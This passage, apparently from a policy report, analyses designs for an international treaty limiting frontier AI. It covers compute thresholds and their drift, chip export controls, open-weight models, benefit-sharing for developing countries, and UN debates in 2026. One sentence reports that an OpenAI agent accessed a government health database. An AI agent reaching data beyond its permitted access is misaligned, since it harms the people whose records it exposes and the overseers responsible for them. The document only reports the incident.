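| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Makers and importers of the best AI chips | Any state that wants those chips | The few chip-making states | Freedom to leave frontier training unregulated | No access to the best AI chips |
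| Ban on large training runs (Scher and colleagues) | All parties, but mainly the United States and China in practice | All parties, until the ban ends | United States and China | Large-scale training and some research | No AI chips, then sanctions and possibly force |
| Five-year cap (Finke) | NATO members and China | Other states that sign | NATO members and China, by assumption | Large-scale training, if they sign | Pressure to sign |
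| Pacing (Amodei) | Anthropic, by choice | Other frontier companies, then perhaps China | No treaty at first | Little, since the steps apply to frontier developers | Export controls on China remain |

In every design the main restraint falls on very few countries at first, but these hold most of the world's AI compute.

### What a state without frontier AI would give up

No one in Ghana trains models using anywhere near 10²⁴ operations, so neither a supervised threshold nor a ban would do much to restrict training there today. The difference would matter if a Ghanaian company later had the means to train a frontier model. A supervised threshold would let it proceed if it passed the audits, while a ban would prevent both Ghanaian and American companies from training such a model.

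The difference matters most to countries close to the frontier. Suppose a frontier model would be worth $2 billion to a country and auditing it would cost $50 million. The table shows the expected cost of each rule, which is the loss multiplied by the chance that the country would otherwise build the model.

| Chance of building a frontier model | Expected cost of supervision | Expected cost of a ban |
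|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 dollars | 2 million dollars |
| 1 in 10 | 5 million dollars | 200 million dollars |

A ban would therefore cost most of the G77 little but would be expensive for a member such as India or the United Arab Emirates. Under the participation condition, the second country in the example would need at least 200 million dollars in payments, avoided penalties or other gains from membership to join.

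The draft ban also treats countries less equally than it appears to. Companies could keep running models they trained before it took effect, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Countries with such models would keep them, while the others could not train their own. The nuclear treaty's 1967 cutoff date had a similar effect. The draft restrains the leading countries more than the nuclear treaty did, however, because it forbids them to build larger models.

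Members without a seat on the council would depend on the two that have one. A hospital network wanting to train a large medical model would need an exemption that either the United States or China could veto. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but buying the machines that make chips would require both governments' consent. Surprise inspections would also require it, so either government could block one on its own territory. In return, the council's members would pay the regular budget.

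Supervision would burden small countries too. Scholefield and colleagues propose that governments require cloud companies to report how much computation their customers use, and that governments allow inspections. Few poorer countries have a safety institute able to test a frontier model. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal for regional institutes to serve countries that lack their own.

### Threshold drift

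Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the amount needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ = 10²⁶ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

after three years. The rate is an average and may already be out of date. One invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself, and Amodei thinks that AI is now speeding up the research. The table therefore also shows an invented rate of tenfold a year. It assumes a training run of 100 days on H100s working at half their top speed, and 2025 prices for the chips alone.

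| Years from now | Operations (threefold a year) | Chips needed | Price of chips | Operations (tenfold a year) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,700 | 370 million dollars | 10²⁶ | 11,700 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 430 | 14 million dollars | 10²³ | 12 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 48 | 1.5 million dollars | 10²¹ | fewer than 1 |

At the threefold rate, the model would fall below a fixed limit of 10²⁴ after a little more than four years. At the tenfold rate, it would do so after two years, and a year later it would need only 12 chips, fewer than the 16 that the draft ban leaves unmonitored. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

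*What drift does to graduation.* A threshold avoids the problem that left Kyoto's list and the ozone treaty's Article 5 out of date, because a country takes on the heavier duties as soon as its companies cross the line. But the meaning of the line changes over time, and the parties have three choices:

- If they leave the threshold alone, dangerous capabilities gradually become available below it. Countries take on no new duties, and the treaty covers less and less of the harm.
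- If they lower it to follow the capability, countries become bound without growing richer or doing anything new. A university with 430 chips could fall under rules written for the largest companies in the world.
- If they raise it as the largest models grow, which Belfield expected governments to do, the rules keep applying to only a few developers. Models as powerful as the ones that first caused concern then escape them.

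Developing countries therefore have a strong interest in who sets the threshold. The draft ban would let the director of its technical body change the threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues would leave the threshold to the safety institutes, most of which are in rich countries. They also describe a treaty proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil under which the parties would review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year. None of these arrangements has a rule like the one the ozone treaty adopted in 1990, which let the parties tighten limits only with the support of a majority of developing countries.

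### Relocation and the countries outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States alone stopped frontier AI development, and that the next competitor would need perhaps two years if both countries stopped. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country, and they expect most to join once the United States and China agree.

By the same reasoning, a country that slows down alone can gain no more time than its lead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies slowed to half speed while Chinese companies kept their pace, the Chinese would catch up after 14 months. The Americans would have made seven months' worth of progress by then, so the slowdown would have delayed the frontier by seven months. If the Americans slowed to a quarter of normal speed, the Chinese would catch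 up after about nine months, and the delay would again be seven months. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which would require either China's agreement or export controls that slow Chinese companies down.

Companies could also respond to a limit by training their models in a country that has not accepted it. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven" and replies that members would refuse to sell it chips. Its existing chips would soon become uncompetitive as new generations came out. Scher and colleagues' draft goes further. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and would track and authorise sales of other advanced chips, including the processors in phones and computers. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually take "drastic actions" that the draft justifies as self-defence. Many international lawyers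 dispute that self-defence allows a state to strike before an attack is imminent.

Controls on chips work best while training needs thousands of them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips were supplying a substantial part of China's AI compute. China also makes some notable AI chips of its own. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. With threshold drift, the run that takes 11,700 chips today would fall into the range where they are unsure within three years.

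Finke's treaty would let a party withdraw with four months' notice, in case a country outside the treaty caught up. Four months is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if every country able to catch up had signed, so wide membership would allow a stricter treaty.

Trager and colleagues rely on trade in goods for enforcement. Countries could ban imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and Scholefield and colleagues describe such restrictions as a condition of certification. The threat of a ban grows with each new member, as it did under the ozone treaty. A ban could also hurt a country that has never trained a model, if its factories used software from an uncertified country. But it would be harder to enforce than the ozone treaty's ban, because customs officers can test a refrigerator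 for CFCs but cannot tell from a shirt which AI model planned its production.

Critics in China object to using technology controls at all. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by Chinese experts, argues that export controls weaken countries' ability and willingness to cooperate on safety. It calls for a system centred on the UN. Belfield answers that the existing American controls shut China out completely, while the chip agreement would give it a way back in if it could prove compliance. Belfield concedes that such an agreement, like the nuclear treaty, could be criticised for dividing countries unfairly, and expects large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it.

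### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, change it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. A limit on training in the United States and China does not affect copies already running in other countries.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using weights that are already public. They would forbid anyone to use more than 10²³ operations to train an old model further, so users could adapt it but not greatly improve it. In 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence just by being run. If a published model could do that, governments would have to control its everyday use as well as its training, which Scher and colleagues expect would be far more intrusive.

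Regulators have to identify dangerous models before they are published. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a developer may release a high-risk model. Scholefield and colleagues would let a safety institute stop development if it feared malicious use, and they propose security audits to prevent theft of the weights. Both proposals depend on testing, which Scholefield and colleagues call an immature science.

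Limits on frontier AI could also deprive poorer countries of larger open-weight models. A government or company that cannot afford to train a large model can run a published one on its own machines, without a foreign company's permission. Under the draft ban it could keep the models it has, but developers could no longer train larger ones. Strict release rules could also reduce the supply of open models, even for countries that the threshold does not restrict.

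## What benefits could be promised in return, 2023 to 2026

Most designs for an AI treaty would ask states without frontier AI to accept inspections or limits on trade, or to give up their own ambitions to develop it. In return, negotiators could add a benefit commitment, a treaty promise of money, technology, access or training for these states. Scholefield and colleagues see such promises as a way to attract countries far from the frontier.

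### What could be shared

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares the main options. Supporters of sharing may want to help poor countries grow, make them less dependent on foreign technology or win allies, and each aim favours a different kind of help. Negotiators who use benefits as an incentive also need to know whether members could withdraw them from a state that breaks the rules. The table gives rough answers, drawing on the paper's analysis. The figure for computing time assumes $2.50 per chip per hour.

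| Benefit | Who would supply it | Cost to the supplier | Can the supplier stop it? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Governments, charities | The sum itself | Yes, until payment | Very little |
| Computing time | Cloud companies, with subsidies | 22 million dollars a year for 1,000 H100 chips | At once | Yes, if nobody checks its use |
| Access to models | AI companies | Computing costs, which are falling fast | At once | Some, though companies can refuse requests |
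| Model weights | AI companies | Lost sales | No | More than any other benefit |
| Training | Universities, companies, UN agencies | Mostly teachers and scholarships | Only future courses | Slowly, through skills |
| Share of profits | AI companies or their governments | Nothing until profits are very high | Yes, unless the promise is binding | Very little |

Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, so they may value it more than computing credits worth the same amount. Governments could provide it by taxing AI companies and increasing foreign aid, but only five of 31 donor countries met the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

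*Computing time.* A cloud company can cut off a developer in Ghana within minutes, but chips already in Ghana are hard to take back. The company would still have to check what its users were running, because 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft ban, in about 12 days. Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers could classify users' work to detect risky training, and that future chips might have built-in controls, though engineers have yet to show how well these would work.

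A promise of cheap access to today's AI models would soon lose its value. In January 2025, a moderate user of a leading model on a company's servers paid about 18 dollars a month, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have fallen quickly since then, and Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of performance drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, what cost 18 dollars would cost about 1.40 dollars a year later. Early access to the newest models would be worth more.

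AI companies can already exclude whole countries. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main services in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus or Syria. But almost every other country could buy access, so access would give a government a reason to join a treaty only if members withheld it from outsiders or charged them more.

Publishing model weights is generous but gives states little reason to join a treaty, because those outside it can download the weights too. Pandemic negotiators have the same problem with pathogen genetic sequences. Developers could give weights privately to member governments, but a thief or a careless official could then release them to everyone.

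Training is cheap and popular, but graduates may emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there in 2022. A UN-backed network of training centres has begun to form, and 14 countries had nominated institutions, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Vietnam, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Its members signed a framework agreement in Geneva, Astana Hub reported. As with nuclear training, nobody can take skills back from a state that later breaks the rules.

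*A share of profits.* Under a 2019 proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. A company that promised 10% of annual profits above 100 billion dollars would give nothing on profits of 90 billion and 2 billion on profits of 120 billion. Companies may readily make such a promise while the threshold looks remote, and regret it later. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and planned to pass any excess to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Dennis and colleagues also describe a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Such a fund would not depend on the companies' goodwill.

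Many of these benefits do little alone. Computing time, for example, does little for a country without engineers or reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with internet connections and with AI tools for specific tasks in health or farming, which carry little risk.

Two proposals would each put several benefits under one institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and supply them to countries that the market serves badly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would create a joint laboratory by treaty and share its results among the member states. Its staff would need security checks, which might keep out experts from some of the countries it was meant to include. Adan, Wiaterek and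 colleagues argued in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that AI governance still has no systematic way of sharing benefits, and looked for one that would balance access against safety.

### The UN's plan for voluntary financing

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres set out the financing options that the Global Digital Compact had requested. His main proposal was a Global Fund for AI with an initial 1 to 3 billion dollars, at least ten times the sum in the compact's first draft.

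Guterres sorted countries into five tiers by their AI capability. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity, little usable data and very few experts, while tier 4 countries train their own large models. The fund would concentrate on tier 0, with some help for tier 1, and aim to move a group of countries up one tier in two to four years. Countries would graduate from the fund as their capability grew. To move up, they would need basic computing power, data, skills, existing models to adapt and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

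| Option | How it would work | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from technology platforms | Companies donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions | Airline ticket charge that has raised over 2.5 billion dollars for health since 2006 |
| Bonds | Donors sign binding pledges, and investors advance the money | Vaccine bonds, backed by pledges of 10 to 20 years |
| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel debt if the debtor spends the same amount on AI capacity | None named |
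| Payment by results | The fund pays when a country reaches agreed milestones | The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria |
| Gifts in kind | Companies supply computing credits or courses at or below cost | Existing training programmes |

Raising 3 billion dollars through the platform contribution would take 6 trillion dollars of transactions at the top rate of 0.05%, roughly a year of the world's online retail sales, and 30 trillion at 0.01%. The airline charge is also a weak precedent, because governments that adopted it made passengers pay it as a tax. Bonds look stronger. Vaccine bonds nearly doubled the budget of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, in its first five years, and donors could not easily back out because they had signed legal commitments to repay the investors.

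Guterres listed no pledges to the new fund in 2025. He asked again for the 3 billion dollars at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July the South Centre was still asking governments to establish the fund, in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, five weeks before Guterres was due to leave office, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). No government appears to have publicly promised it money.

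Donors have announced much larger sums elsewhere, including a $60 billion African fund and €200 billion of investment in the European Union. Guterres warned that several of these announcements did not identify a funding source. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 other vulnerable states might get nothing from any recent scheme.

The Global Fund would ask recipients for plans and results but would not require them to accept any limit on AI, so a country could take its money and stay out of a safety treaty. To use the fund to draw countries into the treaty, negotiators would have to reserve at least part of it for parties, as the ozone treaty did with its fund.

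### Rival offers outside any treaty

Both frontier AI states already offer AI to other countries on their own terms. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and that China launched it a year later with 29 signatory countries. Chinese companies also publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which any government can use without joining anything.

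President Trump created a programme to export American AI technology by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security tools and applications, and the US government can help foreign buyers with loans and guarantees. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Earlier American efforts were small. The US export credit bank approved nearly 8 million dollars for purchases of AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023, and a 2024 partnership pledged 100 million dollars for training and access.

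Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. This rivalry could weaken a treaty. If a country can get training from Beijing anyway, the same training from a treaty fund adds little. If either power keeps selling chips to countries outside the treaty, an embargo will not hurt them. A supplier might also make its help conditional on staying out of the treaty, and the treaty's members would then have to match the help a country gave up by joining.

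The American programme is mainly a way of selling products, so a poor country gains only if it can afford them. Rival offers could even help the treaty if both powers joined, because each could limit its existing programme to members at little extra cost. The greatest danger to the treaty's appeal is that one of them stays outside and keeps supplying everyone.

### What three invented states would ask for

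Under the participation condition, the smallest benefit (T) that will bring a state in equals its costs (c) minus its gains from its own restraint (b) and from avoided penalties (S). A benefit counts towards T only if the state would lose it by staying out.

T = c − b − S, or nothing if that is negative.

Suppose a treaty bans large training runs everywhere and its members refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. All the figures below are invented and are given in millions of dollars a year.

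- A poor state has no AI industry. Reports and extra officials would cost it 3, and the chip embargo would cost it 1 because it buys so few.
- A middle-income state hosts foreign data centres. Inspections would cost it 20, and it would lose 60 from customers who wanted to train large models. Staying out would cost it 150 in new investment.
- An ambitious state wants to build its own frontier models. Success would be worth 3,000 a year and has a one-in-five chance, so the ban costs it 600, plus 20 for inspections. Staying out would cost it 250.

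| Millions of dollars a year | Poor state | Data-centre state | Ambitious state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of joining (c) | 3 | 80 | 620 |
| Gain from its own restraint (b) | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Penalty avoided (S) | 1 | 150 | 250 |
| Price with the embargo | 2 | 0 | 350 |
| Price if a rival supplies outsiders with chips | 3 | 75 | 600 |

The data-centre state joins without payment while the embargo works, but asks for 75 million dollars once a rival offers chips. The poor state asks for little in both cases. But if the rival also gives it training worth 10 million dollars a year on condition that it stay out, the payment it asks for rises from 3 million to 13 million dollars.

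If a poor state has so few engineers that it can use only a quarter of its computing credits, donors must give it $8 million in credits to provide $2 million of value. Cash or an internet connection would be cheaper.

Suppose there are 60 poor states, 20 data-centre states and five ambitious ones. With a working embargo, getting them all to join costs $2 million a year for each poor state, nothing for the data-centre states and $350 million for each ambitious state. The total is $1,870 million a year, 94% of which goes to the five ambitious states. Without the embargo, the total is $4,680 million. The UN's proposed fund would have $750 million to $1,500 million a year if it spent $3 billion over two to four years. That is many times the $120 million the 60 poor states would need to join, but the fund is not meant for countries advanced enough to plan frontier models.

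Paying each state its own price would be efficient but hard to defend, because the poorest members would receive 2 million dollars each while states that had announced big plans received 350 million. Other governments would also have a reason to announce plans, much as China built new halon plants while the ozone fund was paying to convert old ones. Paying every state 350 million would raise the total to almost 30 billion a year.

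Negotiators could lower the price by letting the ambitious state train large models under supervision. Its cost might then fall from 620 million to 60 million, and it would join without payment under the embargo or for 40 million without one. Allowing this would save far more money than refining the benefits, but those who think frontier training itself is too dangerous would not accept it.

### Broken promises, dual use and slower progress

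Poorer countries have reason to doubt promises of future benefits. Rich countries met their climate finance goal two years late, and Dennis and colleagues expect potential recipients to be sceptical of AI companies and frontier AI states too. The more recipients doubt a promise, the more donors have to offer. If the ambitious state thinks a promise has a 70% chance of being kept, it values a promise of 350 million dollars at only 245 million, and donors would have to promise 500 million for the offer to be worth 350 million to it.

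Providing benefits in advance reduces the problem, as do binding pledges of the kind behind the vaccine bonds. But if a treaty's members provide every benefit in advance, they have nothing left to withhold from a state that cheats. Benefits that suppliers can stop at any time help with enforcement, but recipients fear them for the same reason. A government that runs its hospitals on a foreign AI model could face a threat to switch the model off over an unrelated dispute. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could restrict trade in a technology and then offer to ease the restriction as if that were a benefit. One remedy would be to let a committee decide when to suspend benefits and require majorities of both recipients and suppliers, as the ozone fund does, so that no supplier could use the threat alone.

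AI is a dual-use technology, and widely available models could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The harm might fall hardest on poor countries with weak defences. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping models on their own servers, limiting how customers modify them and checking for misuse. But recipients would then have to accept foreign monitoring, so governments that wanted technological independence would not get it.

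Shared technology can also raise a state's price. Suppose members give the ambitious state computing power that doubles its chance of building a frontier model, from one in five to two in five. The ban's annual cost to that state rises from 620 million to 1,220 million dollars, and its price under the embargo rises from 350 million to 950 million. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that some kinds of sharing could draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. For such a state, money or access to other countries' models is a safer offer than chips.

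Some critics object that sharing scarce chips would slow the leading developers and delay discoveries that would have helped everyone. A modest scheme would have only a small effect. Giving each of the 60 poor states the use of 1,000 H100s would take 60,000 chips, or about 0.35% of the world's AI compute, and cost $1.3 billion a year.

The limits themselves could slow progress much more. If faster AI would have raised the poor state's income by 0.2%, and its economy produces 20 billion dollars a year, the treaty costs it 40 million dollars a year. If the other states go ahead, it bears that loss whether or not it signs, so the loss does not affect what it would need to be offered to join. The loss does give it a reason to oppose the treaty during negotiations.

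Supporters of limits can reply that poor countries have yet to use most of what existing models can do. When the United Nations published its scientific panel's first report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that AI's benefits go "where institutions, skills and data already exist". If so, help with building institutions, skills and data could benefit a poor country more than faster progress in frontier AI. The reply is less convincing for advances that would reach poor countries without any effort by them, such as a cheap new malaria drug. A share of profits would also be a bad way to compensate countries for joining a treaty that limits AI, since the limits could slow progress and keep profits below the threshold at which companies start to pay.

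## Positions and votes on AI at the United Nations in 2026

The UN General Assembly had adopted its four main texts on civilian AI without a vote. But in February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the 40 people Guterres had recommended for the scientific panel. Its delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

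Support for the panel was broad, although 72 members did not vote. The EU welcomed it in a statement joined by Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland, all of which voted against a Russian text about the panel in November. Support for the panel does not imply support for limits on AI, since the panel may not recommend any.

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

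### What the G77 asked for before Geneva

Uruguay spoke for the G77 in the talks to prepare for the first Global Dialogue. After welcoming Guterres's financing report in January, the G77 complained on 8 April that the co-chairs' plan for the meeting left out the proposed Global Fund for AI. It asked what the co-chairs had done about travel funding for delegates from developing countries, and urged them not to hold sessions at the same time, because many of its delegations are small. It also wanted to discuss data centres' use of energy and water, and the mining of minerals for AI hardware, much of which takes place in the Global South.

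A month later, on 8 May, the G77 made more technical requests. It asked for better access to "foundational models", the large general-purpose models that others can adapt, and to computing resources, which it had left out of its statements of 2023 and early 2024. It insisted that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies".

The G77 also argued in May that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", the closest it came to asking for binding rules. It was referring to bias, surveillance and manipulation, and it did not specify which states or companies the rules should bind. In the same speech, it warned that restricting technology flows could widen the gap between countries. The two positions are compatible if the rules apply to AI companies and the restrictions are export controls, but several proposed treaties would use export controls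 to enforce their rules.

### The first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. If all 163 countries were UN members, at least 88 of them had joined none of the seven earlier AI initiatives.

The G77 told the meeting that AI was "first and foremost, a development issue". Its demands had become milder since the spring.

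| Subject | 8 April | 8 May | July, in Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Discuss the Global Fund for AI | "Adequate, predictable and accessible" finance | Put voluntary financing options into practice |
| Rules | Discuss the accountability of companies | Voluntary approaches alone are not enough | Safeguards are essential, but countries need help to apply them |
| Restrictions on technology | Discuss the effect of "unilateral coercive measures" | Examine restrictions carefully | Not raised |

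The group accepted voluntary funding, although it had called a voluntary approach insufficient for risks. It tied safeguards to "concrete support to ensure that all countries can implement them". The ozone treaty's 1990 finance clause rests on the same reasoning, that poorer countries' compliance depends on the help they receive. The group did not invoke CBDR in any of the three speeches.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the consultations, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The ranking suggests what governments would ask for first, but it does not show how much safety they would give up for more training or computing power, or whether they would accept a safety rule in exchange.

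Guterres put both halves of a possible bargain to the meeting. He asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. He also asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, as a co-chair of one session recalled the next day in a UN transcript. The co-chairs of the Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, then identified four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

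- AI can help development if countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights and protect children at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

Access and capacity appear in the first two points. Baselines for frontier systems appear in none of them.

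The scientific panel found in its preliminary report that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. At that rate, their capacity at the second Dialogue in May 2027 will be 2.7 to 5.7 times what it was at the first, ten months earlier. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise its evidence.

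The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Some experts at a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought Geneva was the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works on human rights in technology, objected in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that speakers seldom specified who was responsible for harm, including the companies building ever more powerful systems. It also saw no clear path from discussion to action.

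### Positions at the September session

AI was a leading subject when heads of state and ministers met in New York in September for the General Assembly's annual debate. Of the 194 delegations that spoke, 128 raised it, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations mentioned AI than climate change.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of governments outside the West and China. The right-hand column below is an inference about how each might respond to a limit on frontier training, which none of the speakers was asked about directly.

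| State | Speaker's position | Likely response to a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Wants a UN convention on AI | Open to binding rules of some kind |
| Pakistan | Takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but fears gatekeeping | Could accept one if access stayed open |
| Barbados | Every state must have the chance to shape the rules | Depends on who writes it |
| DR Congo | Backs the Global Dialogue and a fund for capacity-building | Depends on the money |
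| India | Every nation has a right to develop its own models | Would resist a ban |
| Nigeria | Refuses to give up its technological future "to paranoia" | Doubts the need for one |
| Argentina | Promises not to regulate in advance | Opposed |

All of these states except Türkiye belong to the G77, whose joint statements do not show how much its members disagree. Turkish President Erdoğan called a common legal framework for AI "long overdue". A day later, Argentine President Javier Milei objected that government control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create.

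Pakistan came closest to setting terms for a limit. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The worry is reasonable because if the leading companies slow down together but keep selling their existing models, while newcomers must pass tests that the leaders helped to write, the slowdown protects the leaders' market as well as the public. A treaty could address part of the objection by giving developing countries a vote on the tests and guaranteed access to existing models. A government that wanted to train a frontier model itself would be harder to satisfy.

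India may be such a government. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended every country's right to develop its own models and use them for its national goals. That position could accommodate supervised training, since India could build its models and submit them to inspection, but hardly a ban. He also offered to make AI part of India's partnerships with the rest of the Global South, so India could supply benefits as well as receive them.

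A limit would take little away from Nigeria today because nobody there trains frontier models, so its position is harder to explain by immediate losses. Vice President Kashim Shettima, who delivered the speech, acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war but stressed what it could do for health care, schools and farming. If Nigerian leaders believe limits would delay those gains, they have a reason to oppose a treaty even though its limits would never apply to them.

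Milei's speech matters for leakage because he promised limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, along with tax incentives. A developer escaping regulation elsewhere would look for these terms. Argentina would still need chips from suppliers that the United States can influence.

Some African governments presented their minerals as leverage. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, of which her country is the largest producer. South Africa's foreign minister also tied the continent's minerals to its demand for a stake in the rules. Governments can physically withhold minerals, just as they can withhold the virus samples at issue in the pandemic talks. But doing so would be expensive for countries that depend on mineral exports, and buyers can often turn to other suppliers.

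France chaired a Security Council meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. It was the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database.

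The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, and from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face. None of the four came from a developing country. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio listed the concentration of power as a major threat, along with misuse and loss of control, so Pakistan's complaint overlaps with the safety case on this issue. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban needs no differentiation because it would bind every state equally and place almost no burden on honest ones.

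The United States and China, the two frontier AI states, disagreed openly. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. He also argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to work together and to give development and security equal weight. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) contrasts an American refusal of international controls with a Chinese call for shared governance. But such a general call commits China to nothing, and in Xinhua's account Fu proposed no limit that would apply to Chinese developers.

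Russia took a third position. Its deputy ambassador argued that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should be based on consensus. Two months later, Russia put a text on AI to a vote, knowing the vote would be contested.

### Agreements among smaller groups

Several governments looked for agreement outside the General Assembly. On 21 September, Finland and Norway issued a *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They asked for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and asked governments to explore an international institution. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported the call at its launch, about a ninth of the UN's membership. The call resembles the proposals for supervised training more than a ban, because a developer that passed the tests could still release its model.

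The United States and China also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation described as one of three levels at which AI governance was moving, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN. A deal between these two governments can cover most of the world's AI compute without any other state's consent, much as Washington and Moscow made most nuclear cuts bilaterally. But a deal on incidents addresses what happens after something goes wrong and does not slow anyone's AI training. It also shows that Kratsios's "total" rejection of global governance leaves room for agreements with a rival.

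The United States also has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June, Tanner and colleagues reported. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. The countries that joined Pax Silica there included Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, all G77 members. El Salvador co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue less than two weeks later, and Costa Rica had helped write the resolution that created it. Smaller states evidently see no need to choose between the UN and a coalition led by a great power. China's new cooperation organisation also has its own signatories.

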